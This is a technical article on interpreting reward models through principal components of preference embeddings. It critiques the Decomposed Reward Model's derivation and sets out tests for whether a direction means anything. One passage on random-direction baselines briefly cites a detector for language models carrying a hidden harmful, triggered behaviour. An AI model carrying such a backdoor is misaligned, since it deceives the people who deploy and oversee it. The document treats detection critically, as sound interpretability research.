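# Interpreting reward models through linear directions: what principal components of preference embeddings can and cannot show

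## Reward models, embeddings and what it means to interpret a direction

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and to choose among several drafted answers. The network usually turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, with fixed weights. A weighted sum is easy to split into parts, and researchers have tried to read the parts as human attributes such as safety or humour. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, using a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in a dataset. It is much harder to establish that a given part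 means anything than to split the sum.

### What a reward model is for

A language model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word in a very large body of text and then in a smaller set of good example answers. To get beyond imitation, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. A program that plays Go is rewarded for winning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that no comparable reward exists for a helpful answer, so someone has to build one from data.

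Writing ideal answers for a model to copy is slow and expensive, and most people are better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one. The usual training data therefore consist of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a human annotator or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model.

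After training the reward model on these comparisons, developers freeze it and train the language model to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They can also use the reward model while the chatbot is running to discard lower-scoring drafts. The practical reason to interpret reward models is that their mistakes affect the chatbot's answers in both uses. Nadaf (2026), describing *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, argues that errors in a reward model's preferences carry over to the language model, often in amplified form.

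Some systems have no such score. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *RRC* (2026) also distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, which write a judgement in words. Only discriminative models end in a weight vector that an analyst can decompose.

### From an answer to a score

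Developers build a discriminative reward model by taking a language model already trained on text and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has a single output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this recipe for networks with 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The network keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it layer by layer. The reward model uses only the last token's final vector, which is computed from the whole text.

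That vector is the embedding, φ(x,y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. It has d numbers. Luo and colleagues give d = 2,048 for the small open model Gemma-2B and d = 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The reward head is a second vector w of the same length, and the score is their dot product:

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Some reward models add a constant b at the end, including those in *CRISP* (2026), which are trained to judge cultural propriety. *CRISP* trains the whole network along with the head, while Luo and colleagues keep the network fixed and change only the head. In both cases nearly all of the computation happens inside φ, so a direction in the embedding can represent only what the network encodes there.

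The training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write y_c for the preferred answer and y_r for the rejected one. The model sets the probability of the observed choice to

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Training adjusts the weights so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Now put the dot products in place of the scores:

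r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) = w·φ(x,y_c) − w·φ(x,y_r) = w·z, where z = φ(x,y_c) − φ(x,y_r)

The probability is σ(w·z), which depends on the two embeddings only through their difference vector z. The constant b cancels, as does anything else that adds equally to both answers' scores. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that the comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift, which may differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, which does not require assuming that human values are a single number.

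Geometrically, a preference is a direction in embedding space. If w and z are drawn as arrows from the same point, the reward model agrees with the judge when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, because w·z is then positive, and disagrees when the angle is greater.

For example, let d = 2 and w = (2, 1), and let the preferred answer have embedding (3, 1) and the rejected one (2, 2). The scores are 7 and 6. The difference vector is z = (1, −1), so w·z = 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(w·z) is about 0.73. Adding (10, 10) to both embeddings raises the scores to 37 and 36 but does not change σ(w·z).

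### Why any basis will do

A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in the space, each vector in exactly one way. In an orthonormal basis the directions are all perpendicular and have length one, which makes the building easy. For directions u₁ to u_d, the amount of each one in w is just w·uᵢ, so

w = (w·u₁)u₁ + … + (w·u_d)u_d

and the score difference splits in the same way, into d terms of the form (w·uᵢ)(uᵢ·z). It is tempting to read each term as the contribution of one attribute. The two-dimensional example shows what is wrong with that. Here is the same pair of answers and the same reward head in three orthonormal bases:

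| Basis | First direction adds | Second direction adds | w·z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who had named the directions would explain the result differently for each row. In the first, the answer won on one attribute despite losing on the other. In the second, it tied on one and won on the other. In the third, the first direction points along w, so only one attribute ever counts, for this pair or any other. All three explanations are exact, as are the infinitely many others that come from rotating the axes by a different angle.

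Luo and colleagues write that any human preference is a linear combination of their basis vectors. For preferences that take the form of a reward head, this follows from linear algebra, and it would still hold if the axes were randomly generated or the embeddings were noise. It is therefore not evidence that the axes mean something.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect a direction to have a meaning is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level properties of a text lie along directions in a network's internal space. It grew out of a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase's current popularity to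 work on toy networks in 2022 and counts 612 papers that had used it by December 2025. A substantial fraction of the papers it reviews assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the standard formal treatment of linear representation. It identifies at least three things people have meant by the term. The first is that a property corresponds to a shared line, along which all pairs like king and queen differ. The second is that a weighted sum can measure the property. The third is that adding a vector can change the property while leaving others alone. The paper's experiments on the language model LLaMA-2 support all three for concepts such as male versus female and English versus French.

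They also found that training does not determine which directions are perpendicular, which is a problem for any method built on perpendicular axes. The same is true of a reward head. In the example above, suppose we double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve the first weight, so that w becomes (1, 1). The answers are now at (6, 1) and (4, 2) and still score 7 and 6, but the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a direction for reading a property off an embedding and a direction to add to an embedding respond differently to this kind of stretching. The two are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as d numbers.

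The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, has held up badly. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples: some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some place the numbers they add along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong claim, with some further conditions attached, almost certainly false. The weak form, that some features lie along directions, has a great deal of support, because researchers keep finding single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal and that change the model's behaviour when they shift its activations along them. But nothing can refute the weak form, because it allows for features that do not lie along directions.

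For this reason Lee and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, property and dataset. In one of their cases, researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and then looked for directions that gave the colour of the stone on each square. These directions were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers looked instead for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did track the board along directions, but the researchers had first looked for the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

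This evidence does not transfer directly to reward models. A reward head takes its input from the last layer of a network that developers have retrained for a task other than predicting words. The mathematical arguments for linear structure concern the last layer of a network that predicts the next word, while the cleanest experimental results come from middle layers, and the nonlinear cases in the survey turn up most often in the last layer. A claim about a reward direction therefore needs evidence from the reward model itself.

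### Five tests for a direction

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's internal space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Calling a direction an interpretable feature therefore takes more than being able to draw it. Five tests, most of them adapted from the survey's evaluation standards, cover the claims implied by a name like "the safety direction".

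The direction should track the attribute it is named after. For pairs in which one answer clearly has more of the attribute, let z be the vector from the answer with less to the answer with more. The projection u·z should be positive for most of these pairs, including those not used to find or name the direction.

A direction named after one attribute should not track other attributes equally well. Attributes are correlated in real text, so a direction can track a correlated attribute as easily as the target. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that happens to be mostly about men, where a direction fitted to detect French would partly detect text about men. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.2 on each of two controls gives a specificity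 of 0.6. Equal effects on all three give 0.33, which makes it arbitrary to name the direction after the target. They define the ratio for interventions, but it can also be calculated from how far a direction's accuracy exceeds chance on each attribute.

The direction should outperform suitable random directions. This test is the easiest to skip, because high accuracy seems to need no comparison. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for language models with a hidden harmful behaviour, which used a single direction to separate triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. The researchers who built it suspected that the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Searching through many directions also makes high accuracy by chance more likely. If someone scores 100 uninformative directions on 80 pairs, and their errors are independent, the best will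 reach about 64% by luck. For a fair comparison, the random directions should get as many tries and the same freedom to flip sign, and should come from the part of the space where embeddings vary.

Being perpendicular to other named directions does not support a direction's interpretation either, because almost all pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular, and for two random directions in this space its typical size is about 1/64.

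The direction should appear again with new data or a new fit. For methods that start from random numbers, Barez and colleagues recommend running them several times and measuring how well the results match. Principal component analysis gives the same result every time on the same data, so checking its stability requires a fresh sample of comparisons. The direction may also change with context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports such changes, so a direction found from single questions might not hold in long dialogues.

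Finally, moving the embedding along the direction should change the score in the way the direction's name implies. A network can carry information that its later steps never use, so the first four tests, even together, show only that a property can be read from the embedding. In a reward model, adding α times the direction u to the final embedding changes the score by exactly α(w·u), whether or not u means anything, so doing this only checks the algebra. The test has to change the text or an earlier layer instead, and let the network compute the rest.

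A component's contribution to the score can differ widely from the effect of changing that component. Nadaf calculated how much each internal component of two widely used reward models added to the score along w, then swapped that component's activity between the preferred and rejected answers and measured how the score changed. Across about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where perfect agreement would have been 1. The result does not automatically apply to directions in the embedding, because Nadaf tested components of the network. Still, it makes it hard to treat a direction's share of the weighted sum as a measure of what the reward model responds to.

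## How principal component analysis produces reward directions

If every orthonormal basis splits the score exactly, an analyst needs a reason to choose one. The Decomposed Reward Model (DRM) of Luo and colleagues uses the perpendicular directions along which preferred and rejected answers differ most. The procedure is short and takes little compute. The argument that these directions are related to preference is weak, because it depends on a constant whose value Luo and colleagues leave open, and the correct value reverses the conclusion.

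### From comparisons to component heads

Luo and colleagues start from a public collection of about 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by GPT models. They run both answers in each pair through a fixed network and compute the difference vector z. They do this with two reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, and an ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9b-it. The result for each model is a table with one row per pair and d columns.

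The next step summarises that table in a covariance matrix. Write E for the average over all pairs and μ = E[z] for the average difference vector. For a vector a, let aaᵀ be the square table whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢaⱼ. The covariance matrix is

Σ = E[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ]

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The matrix also gives the variance along any other direction, because the projections u·z onto a unit vector u have variance uᵀΣu.

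The first principal component is the unit vector with the largest such variance. Each later component, up to the d-th, has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of Σ, which means that Σ scales each uⱼ by a factor vⱼ without turning it (Σuⱼ = vⱼuⱼ). This factor, the eigenvalue, is the variance along uⱼ. Luo and colleagues report that this step takes less than a minute on CPUs, while training a reward model on Llama-3-8B takes one to two hours on a GPU.

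Each component uⱼ then becomes a reward head that scores an answer as uⱼ·φ(x,y). A component has no natural sign, because if u is an eigenvector then so is −u, and the software picks one of them arbitrarily. Flipping the sign reverses what the head rewards, so a head that favours long answers becomes one that favours short answers. Luo and colleagues therefore keep both versions of their 50 components, which gives them 100 heads.

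### Weighting the heads for a new user

The 100 heads do not yet make a single score. To fit a new user, or a benchmark category that stands in for one, Luo and colleagues take a few labelled pairs and check how well each head predicts them. They use 5 pairs for narrow attributes such as humour and 15 for broad ones such as safety. Write w_m for head number m. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the labelled pairs:

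L_m = average of log(1 + e^(−w_m·z))

A head that scores both answers equally has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The loss approaches 0 for a head that is right by wide margins and grows without limit for one that is wrong by wide margins. The weights are

k_m = e^(−L_m) / (e^(−L_1) + … + e^(−L_100))

and the adapted head is k₁w₁ + … + k₁₀₀w₁₀₀.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of rule, called HyRe, for a different kind of head in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. They train many heads on one network, each to fit the same comparisons. The heads agree on much of the training data and disagree elsewhere, so each is a hypothesis about what people wanted. The weighting works like Bayesian updating. All heads start with equal weight, and each labelled example multiplies a head's weight by e^(−loss). DRM heads are not hypotheses in this sense, because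 nobody fitted them to labels, and every head has a counterpart that ranks all pairs the opposite way.

HyRe also sums the losses, whereas DRM averages them. Suppose two heads have average losses of 0.5 and 0.7. With averaging, the better head gets e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times the weight of the other, whether the user supplied 5 pairs or 500. With summing, the ratio is about 2.7 after 5 pairs and 20 after 15. So a DRM's weights stay spread out however many pairs the user supplies, and a perfect head never gets more than twice the weight of one that scores every pair as a tie.

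For classification tasks, HyRe counts errors regardless of their size. Lee, Williams and colleagues found that the logarithmic loss made the reweighting worse, noting that a single mislabelled example can reduce a head's weight almost to zero. Luo and colleagues keep the logarithmic loss but normalise the embeddings on the labelled pairs, which should reduce the problem.

Now take one component u together with its negative, and call their weights k₊ and k₋. Between them they contribute

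k₊u + k₋(−u) = (k₊ − k₋)u

so two positive weights act as one net weight, which can be negative. It has a simple form. Because log(1 + e^t) = t + log(1 + e^(−t)), the loss of −u exceeds the loss of u by exactly the average of u·z over the labelled pairs. Call that average m. Then k₋ = k₊e^(−m), and

net weight of u = k₊(1 − e^(−m))

The net weight has the same sign as m. The adapted head rewards movement along u if preferred answers lie further along it on average than rejected ones, and penalises it if they lie less far along. When m is zero, the two heads cancel, however large their separate weights, so a chart of the 100 raw weights can make a component look important when it contributes nothing.

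When the margins u·z are all small, the formula gives raw weights close to 1/100 and net weights close to m/100. Adding up the weighted components then gives about one hundredth of the average labelled difference vector's projection onto the subspace of the 50 components. In this limit, the choice of individual components doesn't matter, since any other 50 perpendicular axes for the same subspace would give the same adapted head.

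### The claimed link to preference learning

Luo and colleagues motivate the use of principal components with a short derivation. They assume that the difference vectors average to zero, which they say normalisation can ensure, and look for the head w that maximises

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ|w|²

The first term measures the fit to the comparisons. The second is a penalty, with λ > 0, that keeps the weights small. At the maximum the gradient is zero:

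E[(1 − σ(w·z))z] − 2λw = 0

For small margins they replace the curve 1 − σ(t) with a straight line, 1/2 + ct, and say only that c is a constant. The 1/2 multiplies E[z], which is zero by assumption, so it disappears. With M = E[zzᵀ], what remains is

cMw = 2λw

This is an eigenvector equation. When the mean is zero, M is the covariance matrix, so the best head appears to be a principal component.

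But c is fixed by the slope of 1 − σ(t) at zero, which is −1/4. Substituting this gives Mw = −8λw, so a nonzero w would have to be an eigenvector of M with a negative eigenvalue. M has no negative eigenvalues, because its eigenvalues are averages of squared projections, so the only solution is w = 0.

This does not depend on the straight-line approximation. The exact gradient of J at w = 0 is μ/2, which is zero when the mean is zero, and J has a single peak. The best head for centred difference vectors is therefore exactly the zero head, which gives every answer the same score. Every z points from the rejected answer to the preferred one, so a linear head learns from the average of the z's, and centring removes that average.

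Before adding the penalty, Luo and colleagues state the problem with w fixed at length one, which rules out the zero head. That version does not rescue the argument. For small t, log σ(t) is approximately −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8, so the average fit is

−log 2 + (w·μ)/2 − (wᵀMw)/8

With μ = 0, only the last term depends on w, and the loss is lowest when wᵀMw is smallest. Among unit vectors, this happens in the direction of least variance, which is the last principal component. The logarithmic loss rises more for a confident mistake than it falls for a confident success, so a head that is right only half the time has a lower loss when its margins are small. With margins of ±10, such a head has an average loss of 5.0, while a head whose margins are always zero has a loss of 0.69.

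If one leaves the mean in, the same calculation gives something more useful. The condition becomes μ/2 − Mw/4 − 2λw = 0, and its solution is

w = 2(M + 8λI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix. This is still an approximation for small margins. It is easiest to read along the eigenvectors of M. If uⱼ is one of them and vⱼ is now the average squared projection onto it, the amount of uⱼ in w is

2(uⱼ·μ) / (vⱼ + 8λ)

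The numerator is the average amount by which preferred answers exceed rejected ones along uⱼ. The variance is in the denominator, so for a given average gap, a direction with more variance gets less weight. (Using the centred covariance Σ in place of M changes the length of w but not its direction.) Eigenvectors make the problem easier to solve, but a large eigenvalue is no reason to expect a large weight.

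Luo and colleagues call the relationship "approximate rather than exact", because principal component analysis ignores the labels and preference learning uses them. This caveat seems too mild. If the relationship held approximately, the best head would lie near a leading component, and the corrected derivation gives no reason to expect that. The procedure is unaffected, since none of its steps use the derivation, but the mathematical reason for expecting directions of large variance to be directions of preference no longer holds.

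### What the labels contribute

Swapping the labels on a pair, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one, changes its difference vector from z to −z. Since (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, the pair still adds the same matrix to M. Randomly relabeling all 550,000 pairs would therefore leave M unchanged.

M describes how answers vary, regardless of which ones people preferred. If the two answers to each prompt are independent draws from the same source, M is twice the within-prompt covariance of the embeddings, averaged over prompts. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which evaluates a different way of finding preference directions, uses the corresponding result for answers drawn at random from a whole corpus, where the eigenvalues for the differences are twice those for the embeddings. In that setting, the differences have the same principal components as the embeddings, so finding them requires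 no preference comparisons.

The labels do get in through centring, though not by much. In their appendix, Luo and colleagues say that they used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *PCA*, the defaults subtract the mean of each coordinate, do not rescale the coordinates to equal variance, and ignore any labels. The matrix that DRM decomposes is therefore

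Σ = M − μμᵀ

and a change of labels affects it only through μ.

Subtracting μμᵀ lowers the variance along μ and leaves the variance in every perpendicular direction the same as it would be with shuffled labels. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently the preferred answers lie on one side. If the projections onto μ take only two values, +a and −a, and a fraction p of them are positive, centring removes a share (2p − 1)² of their average square, which is 25% when p = 0.75 and 4% when p = 0.6. The labels therefore have a small effect, and it works against the method because it reduces the variance along the direction in which preferred answers stand out on average, which if anything moves that direction down the ranking.

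The subtraction affects only how DRM finds the components. DRM then applies them to the original embeddings, so preferred answers can still project further along a component on average, and that component can still predict preferences better than chance.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) shows the same effect in language models. Plotted in two dimensions, the internal activations for chosen and rejected answers form two clouds that mostly overlap but have distinct centres. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the two centres came together. Shuffling does not move the points, so a method that uses only their overall spread would give the same result before and after. Across nine combinations of dataset and model family, the gap between the centres in the full space was 2.63 to 3.75 times the typical spread, which is very large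 for clouds that overlap so much in the plot. Much of the gap may lie outside the plotted directions, although a distance computed over many coordinates can also be large without any one direction separating the groups.

### Length and quality

A direction can vary widely across preference pairs without predicting which answer is preferred. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, length and quality. In each pair, the answers differ in length by 10 units, and the preferred answer is equally likely to be longer or shorter, so z₁ is +10 or −10 with equal probability. The answers differ in quality by 2 units, and the preferred answer is better three times in four, so z₂ is +2 with probability 0.75 and −2 otherwise. The two coordinates are independent.

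The average difference vector is μ = (0, 1). The average squares are 100 and 4, and centring reduces the second to 4 − 1² = 3. The principal components are then just the two coordinate axes:

| Component | Variance | Share of variance | Pairs predicted correctly | Bradley–Terry weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (length) | 100 | 97% | 50% | 0 |
| Second (quality) | 3 | 3% | 75% | 0.549 |

The last column comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry model without a penalty. Length does not help predict the choice, so its weight is zero. The weight on quality must make the model's probability match the data, so σ(2w₂) = 0.75 and w₂ = (log 3)/2 ≈ 0.549. The small-margin formula gives a close value, 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Centring the data before fitting would change the quality differences to +1 and −3. Their average across the data would be zero, so the fitted weight would also be zero.

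Statisticians found the same problem in regression, where people used to compute principal components, keep the first few and predict from those. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called it a misconception that components with small variance are rarely useful, and gave four examples in which they mattered as much as those with large variance. scikit-learn's tutorial *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression* shows the problem with a toy dataset, where the method does badly because the quantity to predict depends on a direction of low variance.

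DRM can still succeed here because it keeps more than the first component and uses labelled pairs to weight the heads. Without normalisation and with plenty of labelled pairs, its weighting rule gives a loss of 5.00 to both length heads, 0.63 to the head that favours quality and 1.63 to its opposite. The raw weights are about 0.009, 0.009, 0.718 and 0.264, so the net weights are 0 for length and 0.454 for quality, which is correct up to scale. The principal components supplied only the axes, and all the information about preference came from the labelled pairs used in the weighting.

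The rule can go wrong with only five labelled pairs. Suppose quality predicts the preferred answer in four of the five, and the longer answer also wins four of the five, which happens by luck about 16% of the time. The net weights are then about 0.15 for length and 0.46 for quality. But length differences are five times as large as quality differences, so length adds or subtracts 1.5 in every comparison and quality only 0.9. The adapted head therefore ranks every pair by length and is right half the time on new pairs. Normalising the embeddings reduces this advantage, but length still gets some weight after a lucky run over five pairs.

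The order of the components also depends on units. Measuring quality on a scale six times finer would make its differences ±12 and its centred variance 108, so quality would become the first component. People's preferences would be the same, and a reward head could compensate by dividing its weight on quality by six, as in the earlier stretching example.

### Why leading components may carry preference anyway

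Training sets the scale of a neural network's embedding dimensions, and reward models are trained on preferences. Training may therefore have stretched the embedding space along the reward head, which could explain how the leading components carry preference even though the analysis hardly uses the labels. This is a hypothesis, but there is a simple mechanism for it.

For one training pair with loss log(1 + e^(−w·z)), the negative gradient is (1 − σ(w·z))w for the preferred answer's embedding and the opposite vector for the rejected one's. The loss therefore falls fastest when the two embeddings move in opposite directions along w, and the final layer gives no gradient in any other direction. Training changes the network's weights rather than the embeddings directly, so the embeddings will follow this pattern only loosely. Over many thousands of pairs, training could still make w one of the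 directions along which the embeddings vary most. Principal component analysis would then find a direction close to w without needing the labels, because training had already used them to shape the embeddings.

This works only if training increases the spread of the margins as well as their average, because centring removes the average. That seems likely, since some pairs are easy and others are hard or mislabelled. In the example above, stretching quality by a factor of about 5.8 is enough to make it the first principal component.

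Some of what Luo and colleagues found fits the hypothesis. In both reward models, head_0, the component with the largest variance, had the highest overall accuracy of any single component. They take this as support for the idea that principal component analysis approximates preference learning, but a stretched embedding would produce the same result. They also found that embeddings from reward models worked better for DRM than embeddings from the chat model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* reports that in one small language model, Qwen 3 0.6B, the centres of the chosen and rejected answers were further apart after training on preferences. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because it is a change in the average gap and the model has no reward head.

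However, DRM still beat a trained single head when Luo and colleagues took the embeddings from the chat model, which has no reward head for its embeddings to stretch along. Developers commonly train chat models on preferences too, so this is not a clean counterexample either. A better control would be a language model trained only to predict text. Running the same analysis on it before and after reward training would show whether the first component turns towards w.

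The angle between the first component and w is not enough to show how similar their scores are, because embeddings can vary much more along some directions than others. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares two preference directions fitted to different collections of human judgements. The directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.033, but their scores have a correlation of 0.610. A single axis with about 46 times the variance of the others could produce this if both directions leaned slightly towards it. The test should therefore compare the scores from the first component and w, as well as measuring the angle between them.

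## Why an orthonormal basis need not be a feature basis

Even if the leading principal components help to predict preferences, calling one of them "humour" assumes both that humour has its own direction in the embedding and that principal component analysis finds that direction. The analysis can fail to find it even when every attribute has its own direction.

Take the most favourable case, in which each difference vector is exactly a sum of attributes:

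z = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_m a_m

Here aᵢ is the unit vector along which the network stores attribute i, and sᵢ is how much more of that attribute the preferred answer has (negative if it has less). The vectors a₁ to a_m are the feature basis. Principal component analysis uses only the z's, and it returns d perpendicular axes regardless of the number or directions of the a's.

### Attributes that overlap

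Suppose that politeness and caution vary independently, each with variance 1, and that their directions are 60 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1/2, √3/2). The covariance matrix is then

Σ = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ

Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two attributes, u₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√3 and u₂ = a₁ − a₂. Projecting z onto them gives

u₁·z = 0.87(s₁ + s₂) and u₂·z = 0.5(s₁ − s₂)

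Neither component is an attribute, yet u₁ has a cosine of 0.87 with both the politeness and caution directions. It correctly ranks every pair that differs only in politeness and every pair that differs only in caution. If both attributes vary at once and follow a normal distribution, u₁ ranks pairs correctly on each attribute 75% of the time. An analyst who tests u₁ only for politeness will therefore mistake it for a politeness direction, unless they also test its specificity by checking whether it responds to other attributes such as caution.

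Politeness and caution are independent in the data, but the other component, u₂, rises with politeness and falls with caution, so it looks like a trade-off between them. This contrast appears because u₂ has to be perpendicular to u₁.

Unequal variances help PCA recover only the attribute with the larger variance. If politeness has variance 9 and caution still has variance 1, the first component comes within 3 degrees of a₁. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies 33 degrees from a₂.

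That second component is nevertheless a good detector of caution, because it hardly responds to politeness. The direction that adds a property to an embedding can differ from the direction that reads it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first a representation vector and the second a probe vector. To measure a feature cleanly, its probe must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another, and neither do the probes. They construct cases in which the vectors within each set are highly correlated and every feature is still readable.

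In the 60-degree example, the exact probes are b₁ = (1, −1/√3) for politeness and b₂ = (0, 2/√3) for caution, which are 120 degrees apart. In an orthonormal basis, the vector that reads a coordinate is also the vector that adds to it. Here, reading the two features requires vectors 120 degrees apart and adding to them requires vectors 60 degrees apart, so no perpendicular pair can do either.

A component head turns an embedding into a score, as b₁ does. A head named "politeness" should therefore be compared with b₁, even though "politeness direction" is a more natural name for a₁.

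### More attributes than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular axes, but a network can store more than d features in it if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The simplest case is a plane that holds three attributes pointing 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel. If they are independent with variance 1, then

Σ = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

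Every direction in the plane has variance 1.5, so every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good set of principal components. Software will still return one pair, but sampling noise determines which.

Storing three attributes in two dimensions works only if they seldom occur together. Reading an answer's embedding along a₁ gives the amount of the first attribute minus half of each of the others. If only the second is present, the reading is negative when it should be zero, and a later layer that replaces negative numbers with zero corrects it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks that include this step and found features arranged in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. It also states that it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter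 case, with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that zeroes negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance.

The reward head is a linear decoder with no later layer to correct its errors. In the three-spoke plane, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so the rewards w·a₁, w·a₂ and w·a₃ must sum to zero. A head that gives +1 for a unit of each of the first two attributes must give −2 for a unit of the third. More generally, a head with d weights can set the rewards of at most d attributes independently. Taking differences between answers adds an ambiguity. Because −a₁ = a₂ + a₃, a preferred answer with one unit less of the first attribute produces the same difference vector as one with one unit more of each of the other two.

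Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions an embedding needs for linear probes to read its features. Let m be the total number of features and k the largest number present at once. For a fixed error, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and they prove that linear probes need nearly that many. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k). With linear probes, doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, while squaring the total number of features only doubles them. An embedding with 4,096 dimensions could hold far more than 4,096 features if each answer has only a few.

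It is uncertain whether the last layer of a reward model does this. Reward training puts little pressure on the network to pack many attributes into that layer, because its output is a single number. But the network started out as a language model, which predicted the next token from tens of thousands of possibilities, and much of that structure may remain.

A component that responds to several attributes is not by itself evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a single neuron can respond to several features even when the feature directions are perpendicular, because those directions may be rotated relative to the neurons. Likewise, a component can respond to several attributes with perpendicular directions if those directions are rotated relative to the components.

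### Components with nearly equal variance

The three-spoke plane is an extreme case of a more common problem. When two components have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way. The standard result is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply because its denominator contains only the true variances and not the estimated ones. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ the one estimated from a sample, and θⱼ the angle between the true and estimated versions of component j. Then

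sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(vⱼ₋₁ − vⱼ, vⱼ − vⱼ₊₁)

The numerator is twice the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the denominator is the gap between the variance of component j and the closest variance among the other components. A component is therefore reliable when the error is small compared with the gap.

For example, suppose the true variances along two axes are 3 and 1, and the sample contains a spurious covariance of 0.01 between the axes. This error turns the principal components by 0.3 degrees. If the variances are 1.01 and 0.99, the same error turns them by 22.5 degrees, and the bound guarantees nothing because its right-hand side is 1.

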